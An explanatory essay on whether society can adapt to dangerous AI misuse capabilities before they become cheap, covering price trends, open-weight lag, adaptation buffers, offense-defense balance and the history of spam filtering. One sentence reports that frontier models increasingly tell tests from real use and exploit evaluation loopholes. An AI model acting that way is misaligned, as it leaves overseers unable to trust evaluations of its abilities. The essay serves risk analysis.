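# Does society adapt to a dangerous AI capability before it becomes cheap?

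## How does a frontier AI capability become cheap, and what counts as adapting to it?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable that exist at a given date, and only a few companies can afford to build them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites figures of at least $4.6 million for the computing power used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Within months or years, other developers match the abilities that first appeared in such systems for far less money, and some publish the finished model for anyone to download. If an ability is dangerous, say because it helps criminals break into computer networks, more people can then misuse it. But by that time the likely victims may have repaired their software or trained their staff, so the criminals may face better-protected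 targets than they would have when the ability was new.

A *fixed capability* is a set level of ability, such as being able to find a certain class of software flaw, whose price we track over time. The developer pays once to train the model, but running it, called inference, costs money at every use. Companies that sell access usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word.

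### Why the price of a fixed capability falls

Pilz and colleagues break the training price into two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and a training method turns operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the sum invested, f_h gives the number of operations it buys, and f_a gives the performance p that the method gets out of them. Both functions improve with time, so the investment needed for a given performance shrinks. Between 2006 and 2021, the operations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to recognise images at a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates make training an image classifier to a given accuracy about 3.6 times cheaper each year, or some 160 times cheaper over four years. Actual costs fell slightly faster. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy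 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Evidence on language models is thinner. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, a roughly threefold drop each year.

The price of running AI models has fallen too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median list price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, without adjusting for what the models can do. Better chips, better algorithms and smaller models each explain part of this fall. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model that scored higher on the same test of general knowledge, at $0.07 in October 2024. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by distillation, which means training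 a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Competition also lowers prices by reducing sellers' margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked only at models that any company may host, whose sellers have little power to overcharge, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold each year, to better algorithms.

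Estimates of how quickly AI prices fall differ widely. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI took the cheapest model at each date that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks, or standard tests, and fitted a trend to its price per token. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The median was 50, or 200 using only data from January 2024 onwards. The data end in early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write long chains of intermediate steps. Gundlach and colleagues included those extra tokens by measuring the price of running a whole benchmark, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

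*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, using the kind of quality-adjusted index that statisticians use for computers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or by roughly 30% to 60% under other treatments of the data. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but cites Emberson and Roodman (2026), who estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. A job that costs $1,000 today would cost $20 in a year at Epoch's median rate, $100 to $200 at the rate of Gundlach and colleagues, and about $600 at Zhu's.

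The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market, expensive and cheap models alike, while the others follow the cheapest model at a given level. The second approach fits the question of misuse better, because someone who wants to misuse a capability needs only the cheapest model that has it. However, Zhu reports that the lowest prices in the same data also fell more slowly than earlier studies found. Prices also seem to drop in jumps. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when strong, cheap new models went on sale, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. All of these figures rest on tests of general ability, so they are at best a guide to the price of any particular harmful task.

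New abilities, meanwhile, are more expensive when they first appear than earlier ones were. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models got larger and reasoned for longer.

### Open-weight models

A developer that cuts its prices still controls access to its model. Customers send their requests to the company's computers, and the company can refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and run or modify the model outside the developer's control. Users then pay only for hardware and power. Pilz and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall such a model or impose new rules on it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that a small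 team with the parameters can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the strongest open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must outscore the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch says the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

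The lag between frontier and open-weight models also varies by skill. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs. For cyber tasks, Epoch estimates six to seven months and the UK's AI Security Institute four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer, but in August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

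### Who reaches a capability, and when

Pilz and colleagues identify two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance, which helps the richest developers as much as anyone.

Their example has three actors: a large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. "Capability X" appears in any model whose performance passes a certain threshold. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. After one round of efficiency gains, the large investor crosses the threshold, while the other two improve but still fall short. The secondary actor crosses it after a second round, and the individual after a third. By then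 the large investor has moved well beyond X and may have reached another dangerous capability, Y, that nobody else can yet achieve. The large investor keeps its lead as long as extra performance is still useful. In handwritten digit recognition, extra performance stopped being very useful in the early 2000s, when classifiers passed 99% accuracy. Latecomers catch up in fields like that.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone shares equally in new methods, and that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. They then relax these assumptions. In reality, the large investors have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their discoveries secret, which widens their lead. The last assumption affects the timing most. If Capability X costs $100 million to train when new, and the cost falls by 3.6 times a year, the rate for image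 classifiers, a company with $1 million would wait about three and a half years to train it and a hobbyist with $1,000 about nine. But if the company publishes its model's parameters, the hobbyist has X the same day.

That is roughly what happens now. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The four-month lag is therefore the time a well-funded follower takes to catch up and publish. It is weak evidence of how long an individual would need to train such a model alone.

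The difference between a moving frontier and a capability that gets cheaper also matters for policy. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes *frontier targets* from *fixed-capability targets*. A government with a frontier target wants to watch or limit whichever systems are most advanced. These systems need enormous computing clusters, so there are few of them to find, and export controls on chips can plausibly reduce how many organisations can build them. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the American power grid. The amount of hardware needed to reach that level keeps shrinking, and export controls will not stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner places the misuse of AI for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in this second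 category.

### What counts as adaptation

Adaptation falls under Toner's second category. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread, which means changing the rest of society while the capability and its spread stay fixed. They contrast it with *capability-modifying interventions*, which act on the AI system or on who can get it, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, releasing it in stages, or offering it only through the developer's own servers. The contrast follows a familiar one in climate policy, between cutting emissions and building flood defenses to deal with the warming that happens anyway.

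Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible responses using a causal chain of five steps, which they illustrate with spear phishing, or sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. The first step is *development*: somebody builds a general-purpose model that can write such messages. The second is *diffusion*, when the model becomes available to users, including a cybercriminal. The third is *use*: the criminal automates writing messages to a company's staff. The *initial harm* occurs if a message deceives an employee and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files. The last step, *impact*, covers the consequences of that harm. In their example, the company makes arms and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

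Capability-modifying interventions act before the first two steps, and adaptation acts before the other three. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company could keep its staff's names and contact details private, and the state could credibly threaten punishment. (Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance because the threat works before the crime.) *Defense* makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspicious messages, and lets only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. *Remedy* limits the harm after a break-in. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, and the government might give engineers who understand the weapon reasons not to work for the buyer.

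The suitable remedy depends on the victim. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, the spear phisher is after money, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for the people who lost it. Security specialists use the term *hardening* for making a target less likely to be successfully attacked. In this scheme, hardening is mostly defense, with some avoidance. Compensation is also a form of adaptation, but it isn't hardening because it doesn't make an attack less likely to succeed.

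The definition holds the spread of a capability fixed, so total harm can rise even when adaptation succeeds. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the loss from each success. Avoidance reduces the attempts, defense reduces the chance of success, and remedy reduces the loss. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth of them succeed, and each success costs victims $10,000, for a total of $1 million. A cheap model then raises the attempts to 10,000, while better filters cut the success rate to 2%. Losses double to $2 million, but without the filters they would have reached $10 million. Crime figures alone therefore can't show whether a society has adapted, because that also depends on how much harm the same spread would have done to an unprepared society.

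Some adaptation happens without a plan, as when people grow warier of a familiar trick, but Bernardi and colleagues think it usually takes deliberate effort. They describe a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, then identifies and assesses possible responses, carries some of them out, and measures the results. They call the capacity to keep doing this *resilience*. They offer the scheme as an aid to finding responses and don't claim that any of the examples would work well.

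### The adaptation buffer

The cycle takes time. Toner calls the time available the *adaptation buffer*, which runs from when people know that a dangerous capability is coming to when it is widely available. She proposes using this time to adapt, as an alternative to trying to indefinitely prevent such capabilities from spreading.

The buffer starts when people learn that a capability exists or is coming, so its length can differ from the open-weight lag. When OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known pathogens, Toner thought the buffer for that capability had already started, although no model with it was yet widely available. If the lag is four months, a forecast made eight months before the first frontier model has the capability gives a buffer of a year. If the developer notices the capability only two months after release, the buffer is two months.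 Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only once a model is broadly available. Forecasting earlier or delaying wide release lengthens the buffer. Such a delay is what Bernardi and colleagues call a diffusion intervention, and it counts as helping adaptation only if somebody uses the extra months to change the targets, the deterrents or the remedies.

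## Is danger set by what a capability can do, or by its lead over the defenses of its time?

Suppose that people use an adaptation buffer well, and that by the time a dangerous capability is cheap they have repaired the software or trained the staff it threatens. Views differ on whether the capability is then less dangerous than when it was new. On the *absolute-level view*, a capability's danger depends only on what it can do, so a model that can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026. On the *relative-gap view*, danger depends on how far the capability exceeds the defenses in place when somebody uses it. The same model could be a grave threat in 2026 and a minor one in 2030 if grid operators strengthened their defenses in between.

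The absolute-level view, that danger depends only on what a capability can do, is false if taken literally. A program that exploits one software flaw does nothing to a computer whose owner has fixed that flaw. A narrower version, which is worth debating, holds that defenses against the most harmful capabilities won't improve enough to matter, so governments and developers should plan as if capability alone determined the danger.

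### The case for each view

Toner sets out the reasoning behind the narrower version, which she finds most clearly in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. AI systems are getting better at programming and scientific research, and at some point they could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Enough people want to do such things that somebody will try. Society cannot reliably stop these attacks today, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts each of these steps, but she does not accept the conclusion that dangerous models must not spread to malicious actors. To prevent that spread, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into the models.

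This reasoning is most persuasive where one success would be a catastrophe. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 is excellent against fraud but may be far too weak against an engineered plague. A developer that publishes a model's parameters because it expects defenses to arrive also cannot withdraw them if those defenses never come, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks could do permanent damage even if they go unchecked only temporarily. Testers can measure a model's abilities in one laboratory before release, whereas the defenses are scattered across millions of organisations that nobody can inspect. Someone who doubts the absolute-level view might therefore still want rules based on it.

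The relative-gap view starts from the fact that harm requires a vulnerable target as well as a tool. Bernardi and colleagues point to pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom, which rose and later fell. Speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians made cars less deadly, even though they could still kill people. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, applied this idea to AI. As models learn more from less data, more people can reach any given capability, so misuse should increase. They concluded that the net effect depends crucially on how much defenses improve.

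Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also tie risk to society's defenses in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They advise developers to consider where people will deploy a model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how much harm the surrounding society can absorb. The same capability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on that society's resilience at the time of release. This is awkward for open-weight models, because a developer releases them to every society at once, including those with the weakest defenses.

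Supporters of adaptation also point out that a fixed capability is hard to control once it needs only a few chips. Bernardi and colleagues expect that limits on an absolute level of capability would apply to ever smaller developers and perhaps, one day, private citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that restriction can work for long, but a capability can become impossible to contain without becoming any less dangerous.

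### Harm per use and total harm

The two views are easier to compare with the rough formula for expected harm written out:

H = N × p × L

Expected harm is N × p × L, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and L is the average loss from a success. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) uses a related product of the hazard, people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability once exposed. In both versions, a source of harm can grow while its targets become harder to hurt.

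Adaptation can lower any of the three terms, through avoidance, defense and remedy respectively. A falling price mainly raises N. Chan and colleagues imagine ranking everyone with a motive for some attack by how much each would gain from it on balance. Only those who would gain go ahead. When the capability gets cheaper, attacking becomes more worthwhile for everyone in the ranking, so more people do it. The price also falls for governments, which can use the capability to watch for attackers and punish them, and this makes attacking less worthwhile. For small groups planning a chemical attack, Chan and colleagues judge that the capability helps attackers more than it helps those who would deter them. Their argument was about future models, because the models of 2023 did not seem to help with such an attack.

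A lower price could raise or lower p. Attackers can tailor each attempt more carefully, which makes success more likely, but many of the new attackers will be less skilled than the people who paid the original price.

Suppose attempts rise from 1,000 to 100,000 a year as the capability gets cheap, while better defenses cut the chance of success from 10% to 0.2%. If each success costs the victim $10,000, annual losses rise from $1 million to $2 million.

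| | New and expensive | Cheap, old defenses | Cheap, new defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Successes | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Expected loss per attempt | $1,000 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Total loss | $1 million | $100 million | $2 million |

Each attempt is 50 times less likely to succeed, but there are 100 times as many attempts, so successes double from 100 to 200 and total harm rises. Adaptation still prevented 98% of the losses that the same number of attempts would have caused among unprepared victims. Total harm would have fallen only if the expected loss per attempt, p × L, had shrunk by more than a factor of 100, for example with a success rate below 0.1% at the same average loss, or a rate of 0.2% and an average loss under $5,000.

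The view that danger depends on a capability's lead over the defenses of its time is, strictly, a claim about harm per use. People who say that a cheap capability has "become safe" usually mean that total harm has fallen, which is a stronger claim. To support it, they need to show that protection improved faster than the number of attempts grew.

The same arithmetic applies when one success would be a disaster. Ten attempts with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If attempts rise to 1,000 and each one's chance of success falls by a factor of 50, to 0.02%, the chance of at least one success is about 18%.

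### What the relative-gap argument assumes

For a capability to be less dangerous per use by the time it is cheap, five things must be true:

1. Somebody sees the threat early enough to act.
2. A defense exists, or somebody can invent one.
3. The people responsible deploy it before the capability is cheap.
4. It reaches the targets that attackers will choose.
5. It holds against that capability, as attackers will actually use it.

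Defenders can get early warning of a dangerous capability. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. But warnings can also come late, because a model's practical capabilities can appear abruptly even though its measured performance improves smoothly, according to Pilz and colleagues. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could underestimate a model even after testing it in good faith.

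The defense may also have to be invented. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of the airbag, which did not exist when the danger it addresses became apparent. A long buffer helps little if nobody can find an equivalent for the AI capability.

Deployment of defenses depends on how much defenders spend. According to work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), when attackers and defenders in cybersecurity both invest more, the attacker tends to benefit at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. This would favor adaptation in the long run, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that the result assumes companies do invest, and an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

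A defense's coverage limits adaptation as much as its effectiveness does. If a defense covers a share c of the targets that attackers try, and blocks a share e of the attacks on them that would otherwise succeed, the average chance of success falls from p to p × (1 − c × e). To get from 10% to 0.2%, as in the table, even a perfect defense must cover 98% of those targets. With 90% coverage, no defense can push the average below 1%. If attackers can tell which targets are unprotected, they will switch to those, and their success rate will climb back towards 10%.

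Each of the five conditions can be partly met. A defense that arrives a year late still prevents harm from then on, and one that covers half the targets protects that half. So when a condition fails, the original danger rarely returns in full. But nobody can infer that a capability is safe just because time has passed. Someone has to check each condition for that capability.

### Hard cases

Some targets can be hardened only a little or not at all. People cannot replace their immune systems the way a company replaces its software, for example. This weakens the relative-gap view only somewhat, because hardening is just one kind of adaptation. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker who already knows how to make a dangerous pathogen. Such measures work only if the attack needs something scarce that somebody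 can control. If the target cannot be hardened much and everything the attack needs is easy to get, society can do little except remedy the harm afterward, and the absolute-level view is close to right.

A falling price can also destroy an existing defense. Many security checks work because fooling them costs more than it brings in, as banks found with voice authentication when cloning a voice became cheap. If a forgery costs $1,000 and the accounts behind the check hold $500 each, no rational thief will attack them. When the price of a forgery drops to $1, every account is worth attacking, although the bank has changed nothing and the forgeries are no better than before. In such a case the capability is most dangerous some time after it first appears, because the gap between it and the defenses widens as it gets cheaper, until the bank replaces the check.

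New targets can appear as fast as defenders protect old ones. Businesses are connecting AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, to their payments and records. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study what happens when many agents run on the same underlying model. A weakness in that model affects all of them, so adding agents does not spread the risk and makes the group a more attractive target. A capability could become more dangerous without changing if software replaces human staff and is vulnerable to an attack method that defenders had largely defeated when it was used against people.

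The hardest case for both views is a model that becomes more capable after its release. Toner says her strategy could fail if, among other things, somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Chan and colleagues describe several ways to improve an existing model. Users can add scaffolding, software that organises the model's work in steps, or connect the model to outside tools. Both can add substantial ability for little money compared with the original training. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small amount of specialised data. One method cut the number of parameters to be adjusted in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, apparently without loss of performance. A later combination of methods cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15.

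Tse and colleagues advise developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by its behavior on release. Even this estimate depends on the techniques available when it is made. A model might fall below a dangerous level in January but pass it by December because of better scaffolding. A regulator who judges danger by absolute capability will then have cleared a model that is now dangerous, while defenders who judge it by the gap between capability and defenses will have prepared for January's attacks. Both need to track what the whole system can do, including its tools, rather than rely on the model's name.

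### When does a better model help the defender?

By the time a capability reaches everyone, the leading developers usually have something better, and defenders could use it. Some people argue that this is enough protection, since the newest model could always defend against attacks made with older ones. Toner thinks using newer models for defense will work to some extent in some cases, as one part of a strategy based on adaptation.

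Using the best AI models for defense works best where a weakness can be fixed soon after it is found. Pilz and colleagues give the example of security tools that use these models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a related argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing software code tends to help its defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers can fix the ones they learn about. An army, by contrast, keeps the location of its land mines secret because outsiders could teach it little about them.

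The advantage of a better model shrinks near a *performance ceiling*, the point beyond which improvement makes little practical difference, as in handwritten digit recognition. Pilz and colleagues describe two kinds. At a technical ceiling, a model has extracted all the information about a task that its training data contain. At a practical ceiling, its scores can still rise, but users gain nothing from it. For example, a weak language model may already catch most of the harmful phrases in a content filter, so a stronger one adds little. Even at a ceiling, leading companies may have far more computing power than their followers, which lets them run more copies of a model, or faster ones, on defense. That helps with checking a billion lines of code, but much less with a problem the model cannot solve.

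Near a ceiling, the outcome depends heavily on the *offense-defense balance*, which scholars of international relations define as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Pilz and colleagues think that some capabilities may favor offense so strongly that defenders could not make up for it with a better model. For example, a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The designer needs only one agent that works, while the defender needs a treatment that is safe, arrives in time and works against that particular agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues otherwise favor adaptation, but they want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of capabilities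 like these, which brings them close to the absolute-level view.

A defender's lead also depends on who is attacking. A defender with a frontier model has a large lead over an individual with a small budget, but a much smaller one over a hostile state that trains nearly equal models. Unlike criminals, defenders also need permission to use their AI systems. Pilz and colleagues note that an AI system guarding a network might need access to sensitive data and authority to act without human approval, and that protecting people from manipulation might involve monitoring their private messages.

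*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favors. "Offense-defense balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage, or the difficulty of the work, and the goal is to push the balance towards defense whichever side is ahead. These meanings correspond fairly well to N, L and p, which a technology can move in different directions. The advice suits someone choosing which defenses to fund, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, who needs to know how much harm will follow as well as whether it is rising or falling.

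### Defenses that remove an attack and defenses that must keep up

Some defenses end a kind of attack for good, while others only make it harder and need constant improvement. Nagaraj and Lee give this difference a mathematical form. They model an arms race in which the attacker's capability, a, grows by a constant percentage each year, and write the rate of irreversible disasters as

hazard = (1 − χ) × Λ₀ × a × e^(−θP)

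Λ₀ is a constant that sets the scale. P is the amount of hardening the defender has built up, and θ is the effect of each unit of hardening. The term χ equals 1 if the defender has removed the means of attack altogether and 0 otherwise. Removal might mean revoking a credential, deleting a destructive tool, or setting a limit the system cannot exceed. When χ = 1, the hazard is zero however capable the attacker becomes. Hardening alone lowers the hazard but never to zero, and for any fixed amount of hardening, the hazard rises again as the attacker's capability, a, grows.

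Detection, meaning monitoring for attacks and responding to them, is even more demanding in this model. It limits only reversible harm, and it must grow in proportion to the attacker's capability. If that capability doubles every year, detection capacity must double too, while hardening needs to grow by only a fixed amount each year because each added unit divides the hazard by the same factor.

Nagaraj and Lee use invented numbers to compare the costs of removal and detection, discounting future spending by 10% a year. Removing the means of attack has a one-time cost of 2 units. Detection costs 5 units over all future years against an attacker who isn't improving, and 50 against one who improves by 9% a year. A defender with a budget of 8 units can't keep up if the attacker improves by more than 3.75% a year. The comparison shows which of the two a fixed budget can sustain, but not how much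 of one could replace the other, because they protect against different harms.

In the model, hardening also has a weakness, because more capable attackers may discover new kinds of attack that use it up as fast as the defender adds it. As the attacker's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the cost of hardening relative to that of detection falls towards zero if attackers discover no new kinds of attack, but settles at a constant if they do.

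These results follow more from the assumptions than from evidence. The paper is preliminary, its parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee chose the exponential formula that gives hardening its advantage. A truly fixed capability also has a growth rate of zero, so a defender who reaches adequate detection only needs to maintain it. The arms race returns if better tools strengthen old models, or if the same security team must also defend against new ones. Both seem likely, so removal is more valuable than its effect on today's attacks alone would suggest.

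Removal is also narrower in practice than in the formula. Patching a software flaw protects only the copies that somebody updates, and only against that flaw, and an attacker can still use the model to search for similar flaws elsewhere. Rewriting the program in a language that rules out that whole class of flaw makes the model useless for attacking it that way. For programs rewritten like this, the relative-gap view holds in its strongest form, because the price of the capability no longer matters.

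### Evidence that would tell the views apart

If a capability's danger depends on what it can do, an old model should succeed against today's targets about as often as it did when it was new. Harm per attempt should stay roughly level as the price falls, and total harm should grow with the number of users. Well-defended places should do little better than poorly defended ones. If the danger depends instead on the capability's lead over defenses, the old model's success rate should fall over time, and fall soonest where defenses were adopted first. We should also expect attackers to switch to newer models, and the remaining harm to fall mainly on people without protection.

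The cleanest test would run one model, with its original tools, against targets as they were on the day of its release and as they are now. The difference in success would measure how much adaptation has achieved against that capability. Running the same model with the best current tools would show how much the capability has grown. If the model fails against today's targets with the old tools but succeeds with the new ones, defenders have adapted to the original capability but not to the improved one.

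Crime records are a poor substitute for such tests. Attackers drop methods that have stopped working and seek out victims who are still exposed, so recorded success rates can stay high while most targets become much safer. Nagaraj and Lee point out that for the largest attacks on the financial system, the records can instead understate the danger. Most of the recorded crimes are committed by profit-seeking criminals, while the people most likely to attempt a system-wide disaster may not appear in the records until they act.

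Researchers may have no success rate to measure for rare catastrophes, but they can still test the five conditions separately, for instance by checking whether evaluations gave early warning or how many laboratories screen their orders. A year without an attack is consistent with both views, because the defenses may have worked or nobody may have tried.

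## What does the history of spam and phishing filters show?

Email spam provides one of the longest records of a cheap capability meeting defenses that kept improving. Since the 1990s, almost anyone with a computer has been able to send a million messages for very little money. Mail providers have counted those messages, and a few researchers have counted the sales, so we can ask separately whether each message became less harmful and whether total harm fell. Most spam advertises something, such as pills or counterfeit watches. Phishing messages impersonate someone the recipient trusts in order to get a password or a payment, and the same filters screen both kinds.

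### How filters and spammers changed each other

An early defense was the *blocklist*, a shared list of network addresses that have sent spam. Receiving mail servers refuse connections from addresses on the list. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), spammers responded by relaying their messages through hijacked computers with clean records, and so built large *botnets*, networks of such computers under one operator's control.

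The blocklists then got faster. Kanich and colleagues followed 40,864 hijacked computers in a botnet called Storm and found that 81% appeared on one blocklist. Most of these were on the list before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. The rest were listed after a median delay of an hour and a half. But an operator with thousands of machines loses little when one is blocked. Many small mail domains also appeared to have no effective protection.

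A blocklist takes no account of what a message contains. The programmer Paul Graham popularised a method that does in his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. His *Bayesian filter* starts from two piles of old mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages, and counts how often each word appears in each pile. For a new message, it multiplies the ratios together:

odds of spam = prior odds × product of [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

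The frequencies below are invented, for a message that reads "cheap pills today".

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| pills | 8% | 0.2% | 40 |
| today | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |

If half of all mail is spam, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The odds that this message is spam are 1 × 10 × 40 × 0.5, or 200 to 1, which is a probability of 99.5%. The calculation works well even though it wrongly assumes that words occur independently. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

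Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. Suppose that "agenda", "minutes" and "Thursday" each appear in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail, for a ratio of one eighth. Adding all three divides the odds of spam by 512, from 200 to about 0.39, so the probability of spam falls to 28% and the message reaches the inbox. However, the spammer has to guess which words are common in the recipient's mail, because random dictionary words have ratios close to 1 and change the odds little. The trick also becomes less effective as users mark padded messages as spam, because "agenda" then becomes more common in spam and its ratio rises.

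Spammers also got around word filters by putting the words in pictures. The blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) said that spammers were getting past Bayesian filters with randomised text and images, and past address checks with botnets. Image spam faded and returned as filters changed. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) attributes a 30% rise in the average size of spam messages in March 2010 to a new wave of image spam. Botnet operators also began to vary the text. The operators of the Storm botnet sent each machine a template with lists of interchangeable parts, so every recipient got a slightly different message.

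Large mail providers therefore came to rely more on *sender reputation*, scoring each sending address and domain by its history, including how many recipients complain and how often it sends mail to accounts that don't exist. A spammer can reword a message in seconds but needs time to build a good record. But reputation is only useful if senders can't impersonate each other, and the original email protocol let anybody put any address in the "From" line.

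Three standards address this weakness:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the sender against the list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiver verifies it with a public key that the domain's owner has published.
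- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) links these checks to the address the reader sees. It requires that the domain in the "From" line match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

If a bank publishes a strict DMARC policy and the receiving mail server applies it, a criminal can't forge the bank's exact domain, however well written the message is. This is close to what Nagaraj and Lee call removing the means of attack. But authentication proves only which domain sent a message, so a criminal can still register a similar-looking domain and authenticate it, or break into a real account and send from there.

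The standards were largely voluntary until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use them. By then DMARC had existed for 12 years, and the idea that senders should have to identify themselves was even older. Under Google's rules, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must use all three standards, offer a one-click unsubscribe link, and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, though the rules also affected some legitimate senders with badly configured mail.

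### Bill Gates's prediction

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, he proposed to make senders identify themselves or solve a puzzle. Some puzzles would need a human, and others would need a computation that is trivial for someone sending a few messages but burdensome for someone sending millions. He also hoped for small payments on email, according to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, published two years later. A Microsoft spokesman promised slightly less, saying that spam would fall to "a very manageable level", according to Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*.

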